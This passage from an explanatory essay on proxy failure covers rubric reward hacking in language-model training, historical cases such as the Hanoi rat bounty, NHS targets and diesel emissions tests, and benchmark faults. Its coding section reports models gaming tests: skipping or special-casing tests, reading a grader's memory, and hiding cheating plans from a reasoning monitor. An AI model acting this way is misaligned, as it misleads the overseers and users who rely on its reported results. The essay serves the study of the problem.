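So a better judge apparently removed the peak, at least within the range tested. But when the panel compared answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent of prompts, whereas with the rubric it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The failure had moved to qualities that the rubric hardly covered. HealthBench may have missed part of it, because about three quarters of its scoring weight goes to rewarding answers for including something.

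Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a missing-variable explanation. About 90 per cent of the weight in their rubrics rewarded the presence of something, while only about 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Designers can list the facts a good answer should mention, but they can't easily list every way an answer could mislead. The researchers propose adding criteria for what to avoid but haven't tested whether this would help. They also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they trained only one model in each condition.

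### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes part of this explanation. It argues that adding up the scores is itself a cause, because an answer can make up for a serious omission by meeting several easy criteria.

Suppose a rubric for an emergency gives equal weight to four criteria, one for telling the patient to call an ambulance and three for routine reminders. An answer that gives only the reminders gets 75 per cent of the marks. If the criteria count only when an answer meets all four, the same answer gets no marks. A model that seldom recognizes emergencies then gains little from learning to add another reminder.

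The researchers tested this by grouping the medical criteria and giving credit for a group only when an answer met every criterion in it. They also tried having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score. Their full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model after 300 steps. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, the kind of score that training tries to raise.

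| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score, original wording | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The simplest missing-variable view doesn't predict this, because the two rewards contain the same criteria. The overall score is a less clean test, since a judge who reads the criteria as a whole may also consider qualities the list doesn't mention. Removing the failure clauses from ProRubric lowered performance by 2.3 points, a small difference given how much results varied between runs.

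None of these changes brought appropriateness back to its starting level. In a separate set of runs, training on the sum of criteria reduced it from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end. With ProRubric, the decline was slower and smaller, to 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 at the end. ProRubric still adds up the scores of different groups, so the model could still raise its score by adding material that nobody had asked for.

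The problem also depends on the subject. With summed criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Medical criteria were easier to satisfy superficially, because naming an item without discussing it often earned credit. In science, where criteria required derivations, naming an item earned no credit, and grouping the original criteria recovered little.

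*LongTraceRL* (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind in a system that answers questions about long documents. The system's reward combines a score for the final answer with a rubric score. When the researchers gave rubric credit for wrong answers as well as right ones, average performance fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the model tended to list plausible names from the text instead of solving the problem.

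### Ensembles and dropout

Other repairs add no attribute to the proxy. One is to combine the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose five models have errors of equal size, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two. Averaging their scores gives an error with 40 per cent less variance than a single model's. Adding more such models can never reduce the variance by more than half, because the errors they share remain. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' 2024 finding that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

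*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer resources: ignoring a random selection of a rubric's criteria at each training step. For example, a policy may learn to begin every answer with a tidy summary because one criterion rewards good organization. If that criterion counts only half the time, training reinforces the habit less consistently.

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models of three sizes and had a stronger judge score the results. The table covers three runs of an 8-billion-parameter model answering science questions. All three scored highest near step 200, and the table lists how far each had fallen by step 600.

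| Criteria ignored at each step | Highest score | Fall by step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 21.5 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 18.0 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 16.4 |

Dropout reduced the fall without moving the peak much. The researchers extended the runs without dropout and with 50 per cent dropout to two full passes through the training data. Dropout kept its advantage, so it hadn't just delayed the collapse. But the benefit was smaller in medicine, and for the smallest medical model, ignoring half the criteria made no difference to the average late score.

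On average, dropout preserves the full rubric's preference for one answer over another, apart from a change of scale. It adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage comes from a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues think this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows general improvement, but they describe this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Dropout added no new information to the proxy.

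It also matters whether criteria that express the same requirement are removed together. If three such criteria are each removed independently with a 50 per cent chance, all three disappear only one time in eight, so the policy can usually keep earning credit for the same trick. Removing them as a block makes the requirement disappear half the time, and this version gave better late scores at every model size in both subjects. In medicine, however, ignoring 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse late scores than using the full rubric, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

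## What measures used in the world show

Few laboratory experiments that repaired a reward model ran long enough to show whether performance on the true goal would fall again. Governments and companies have used revised measures for years, and some of the results are documented.

### A general mechanism

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that proxy failure is an inherent risk in any system that pursues a goal, including brains, economies and evolving populations. Its first example is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared plague paid for dead rats. When the corpses piled up, they offered one cent per tail instead. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed, and some people farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the farmers released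 their rats, which were now worthless.

Officials switched the bounty from rat corpses to tails to solve a disposal problem. The revised measure left out something the first had included, since a tail doesn't prove that the rat is dead. Going back to corpses would have removed the reason to release tailless rats, but people could have farmed rats for either bounty.

In the general account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. The proxy comes under pressure to fail if the agents have something at stake and can raise it in many ways that don't advance the goal. Actions that raise only the proxy earn the same reward as the actions the regulator hopes to encourage, which advance both, and they often take less effort. Actions that advance only the goal earn nothing. Lincoln Electric once paid its typists per keystroke, and some apparently spent their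 lunch hours tapping the same key.

Agents can game a measure without intending to. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and one observer counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. The race to a teat tests the health of the young, but newborns have evolved unusually strong forearms, so a weak newborn that puts its energy into its forearms can beat a healthier rival. John and colleagues describe addiction in similar terms. Dopamine helps the brain estimate an action's value, and a drug that triggers dopamine directly makes taking the drug seem more valuable than it is.

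Regulators can't use the goal itself as their measure because they often can't observe it, and they can't foresee everything an agent's action will lead to. To choose consistently between options, they must rank them, which requires a single score. A perfect proxy for a complex goal would often need a model that predicts every consequence of every action.

John and colleagues' view is close to the intrinsic view but weaker. They claim that a proxy is under pressure to diverge from the goal, but does so only if nothing counteracts that pressure. They count any divergence as failure, so grade inflation qualifies even if students learn as much as before. They present the link between a system's complexity and proxy failure as a hypothesis that nobody has rigorously tested.

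### What keeps failure partial

Regulators often face selection themselves. A sales department that judges its staff by the number of calls they make may get many short, useless calls. If sales fall far enough, managers have a strong reason to change the measure, and if they don't, the firm may go bankrupt. John and colleagues expect failure to last longest where regulators face few such constraints, as in some public institutions.

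Some proxies are hard to fake because achieving the goal helps to produce them. Others inflate without losing information. For example, if every applicant's grades rise by the same amount, the ranking of applicants stays the same.

Regulators can also keep revising their measures. John and colleagues describe a "proxy treadmill", in which agents find a way around each measure and the regulator responds by raising the required level or adding new criteria. They expect measures to become more elaborate over time, but regulators may still get closer to their goal. Drug companies spent much of the twentieth century finding ways around regulation, and regulators kept responding, but medicines became much safer than they had been when sellers offered arsenic as a universal cure. If that history is typical, a society can make progress even when every measure eventually needs replacing.

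### Would a few more measures be enough?

In one of the 20 commentaries published with the article, Heather Browning and Walter Veit accept the mechanism but doubt that the revisions must go on forever. Animal welfare scientists long relied on signs of stress, such as hormone levels, which are a poor guide to whether an animal enjoys its life. Browning and Veit expect that a few carefully chosen measures of different aspects of welfare would be stable together. Their prediction applies the missing-variable view to one field, but they don't describe a set of measures that has withstood years of pressure.

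In their reply, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (2024), Braganza, John and colleagues took the commentaries as confirming that the many examples reflect one phenomenon. They argue that anyone who ranks options consistently is in effect combining all the measures into one score, and that this score can fail too. Their argument does not establish that it must fail, and they accept that combining measures may lower the risk or slow the failure, because one measure can make up for another's weakness.

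Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues propose keeping a changing variety of measures. They concede that their argument doesn't cover measures that remain separate and sometimes conflict, because such measures don't form a single score to optimize. They still expect trade-offs.

Bruce Burns suggests that the main problem may be a difference in goals rather than the proxy itself. Doctors can choose a treatment for heart attack patients by asking at most three yes-or-no questions, and he suggests that such a crude rule works because doctors and hospitals want roughly the same thing. The bounty on rat tails might also have worked if Hanoi's residents had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did. If so, the same proxy can work with one group of people and fail with another, and adding attributes to it may matter less than what those people want.

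José-Miguel Fernández-Dols argues that proxies fail because goals such as justice are too abstract for any measure to capture. The reply to him is that an imperfect measure can still help people approach a worthy goal.

The exchange also led them to distinguish between a proxy that was always poor and one that got worse because people optimized it. Relying more on the first may still help, but relying more on the second tends to make matters worse.

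### How cases get on the record

The original article lists two dozen kinds of proxy, each with a source for the claim that it failed. We can't estimate how often proxies fail from such a list, because researchers have little reason to study a measure that keeps working. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 measures fail, and that researchers write about half of the failures but only one in a hundred of the measures that work. They will then describe about 25 failures and 10 successes, so most of the published cases will be failures even though 95 per cent of the measures worked. Failures can also be undercounted, because successful cheating may stay hidden for years.

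These records also don't measure optimization pressure. A manager who might lose their job over a target is under more pressure than one who only has to report a figure, but nobody can say how much more. If a revised measure remains reliable, the revision may have worked, or people may be trying less hard to game it.

### Hospital targets and school tests

In the early 2000s the British government gave hospitals and ambulance services in England an annual rating of zero to three stars, based largely on targets. Managers of poorly rated services risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

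A target set in 1996 required ambulance services to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the target counted towards their ratings, some services managed only about 40 per cent. By the end of 2002–03, the worst reported nearly 70 per cent. Some of the improvement was false, since about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. Services also differed in which calls they classed as life-threatening, and the share of calls classed this way ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

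Hospitals had four hours to deal with each patient in an emergency department. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent in the spring of 2004, and patients became more satisfied. But some ambulances waited outside with patients on board, because the four hours didn't start until the patient entered. One hospital met a target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

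So emergency patients probably gained on average, while some eye patients suffered serious harm. The missing-variable view predicts this kind of harm, because the target omitted follow-up care. The altered response times are a different kind of failure, because that target already covered the right quantity but lacked an honest record of it.

In 2017 NHS England replaced the eight-minute threshold for ambulance responses. For the most urgent calls, services now have to average seven minutes and reach nine in ten patients within 15 minutes. Under the old target, delay beyond eight minutes didn't affect the score, whereas every extra minute now raises the average. Response times later became much longer, but demand and hospital crowding also changed, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of the new standard.

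Tests in American schools allow a cleaner comparison, because a second test that carries no rewards can serve as a gold reward model. In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded schools whose pupils improved on a state test. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) compared scores on that test with scores on a national test that had no consequences for schools. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by about 0.6 standard deviations on the state test and by less than 0.2 on the national one. In reading, state scores rose by about 0.75 standard deviations in two years, while national scores didn't rise.

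Pupils' performance on the national test did not clearly fall in either subject, so this was not a proxy collapse, but scores on the state test greatly exaggerated their progress. Kentucky had partly modelled its test on the national one, so differences in subject matter are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The national test remained useful partly because schools gained nothing by preparing for it. If the state had tied its rewards to that test instead, it would have lost the test as an independent check.

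### Testing cars on the road

European regulators used to measure the nitrogen oxides in car exhaust only in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed sequence of speeds. They lowered the limit for diesel cars several times, and from 2014 it was 80 milligrams per kilometre. That year the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, reported that modern diesel cars emitted about seven times the limit on the road. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them.

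From 2017 the European Union also required tests on ordinary roads, using portable instruments attached to the car. At first, new models could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, an allowance the EU later tightened. The new rules largely worked. In 2019 the German motoring club ADAC found that diesels approved under them emitted about three quarters less nitrogen oxide in its own tests than earlier diesels built to the same laboratory limit.

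Regulators measured the same pollutant as before, but under conditions closer to those they cared about. A manufacturer can't easily prepare a car for one particular road journey, and equipment that cleaned the exhaust properly was already on sale, so reducing emissions became the easiest way to pass. The road test still excludes very cold weather and extreme driving. But car makers had strong financial reasons to find a way around the test, so it is better evidence for the missing-variable view than a measure that nobody tried to beat.

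The ICCT estimated that the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 8 per cent in 2001 to about 40 per cent in the late 2010s. Europe then introduced a more realistic laboratory test, which narrowed the gap considerably. In German data the gap was about 8 per cent in 2018, but it had grown to about 14 per cent by 2022. The gap shows only that official figures overstated the progress, not that emissions rose.

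### Coding models that pass the tests

Developers often train and evaluate coding models with unit tests, small programs that check whether other code behaves correctly. Code can pass these tests without doing what the user wanted, though Wang and colleagues note that people often assume such checks are objective and so can't be gamed. In the most direct cases, a model rewrites the tests or interferes with the program that runs them.

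*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how an advanced OpenAI model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. It learned to make the software skip tests, and to end the program before any tests had run in a way the grader counted as success. OpenAI closed these loopholes. In a separate experiment, the researchers penalized the model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough training, it stopped mentioning such plans but continued to cheat, and the monitor that read its reasoning could no longer detect it.

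Publicly available models did similar things. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When METR asked it to make a program faster, o3 searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled part of the timing.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that produced the right answers only for the cases in the tests. For its next models, Anthropic made training tasks harder to exploit and monitored training for this behaviour. It reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 still did this, but about two thirds less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

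*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests to contradict the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but models could still cheat in other ways, such as writing special code for the test cases. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated the cheating. This did not change what the proxy scored and only removed the information that made cheating easy.

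### A benchmark and its successor

A measure can also become less useful when nobody tries to cheat. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 to correct flaws in an older benchmark, after three engineers had checked each of 1,699 problems for unfair tests and unclear instructions.

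OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers examined 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

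That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. The same faults mattered much less when models solved only a third of the problems, because they accounted for a smaller share of the failures.

The second fault was contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, and every model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. A model that had seen the solution knew what the unfair tests required, so higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the answers.

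OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Later in 2026, it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Rise in the best scores | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
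| Faulty problems | 59.4% of the 138 examined | About 30% of the public part |
| Memorized solutions | Some in every model tested | Rarer, and none complete |

The new benchmark had reduced contamination but not the mismatch between descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks took their tests from real projects, where developers had written them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. SWE-bench Pro also had tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, so even if it solved every sound problem, it must also have passed about a third of the faulty ones.

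These audits show that the scores became less informative, which is what Strathern's version of Goodhart's law describes. They are not evidence that the models became worse programmers, which is the kind of harm the intrinsic view predicts. The successor benchmark reduced one fault but kept another, so it doesn't show that a sound benchmark is impossible. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new problems specifically for testing models.

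Some newer evaluations measure whether code is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept, as well as whether it passes tests. In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of it was good enough to accept without further work, often because documentation or additional tests were missing.

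Unlike a fixed set of tests, a maintainer can catch a fault that nobody thought to list. But OpenAI describes grading by trained reviewers as "resource-intensive", and training a model may require millions of grades. Developers who want to train on maintainers' judgement will probably have to use another model to imitate it, and that model will be a new proxy.
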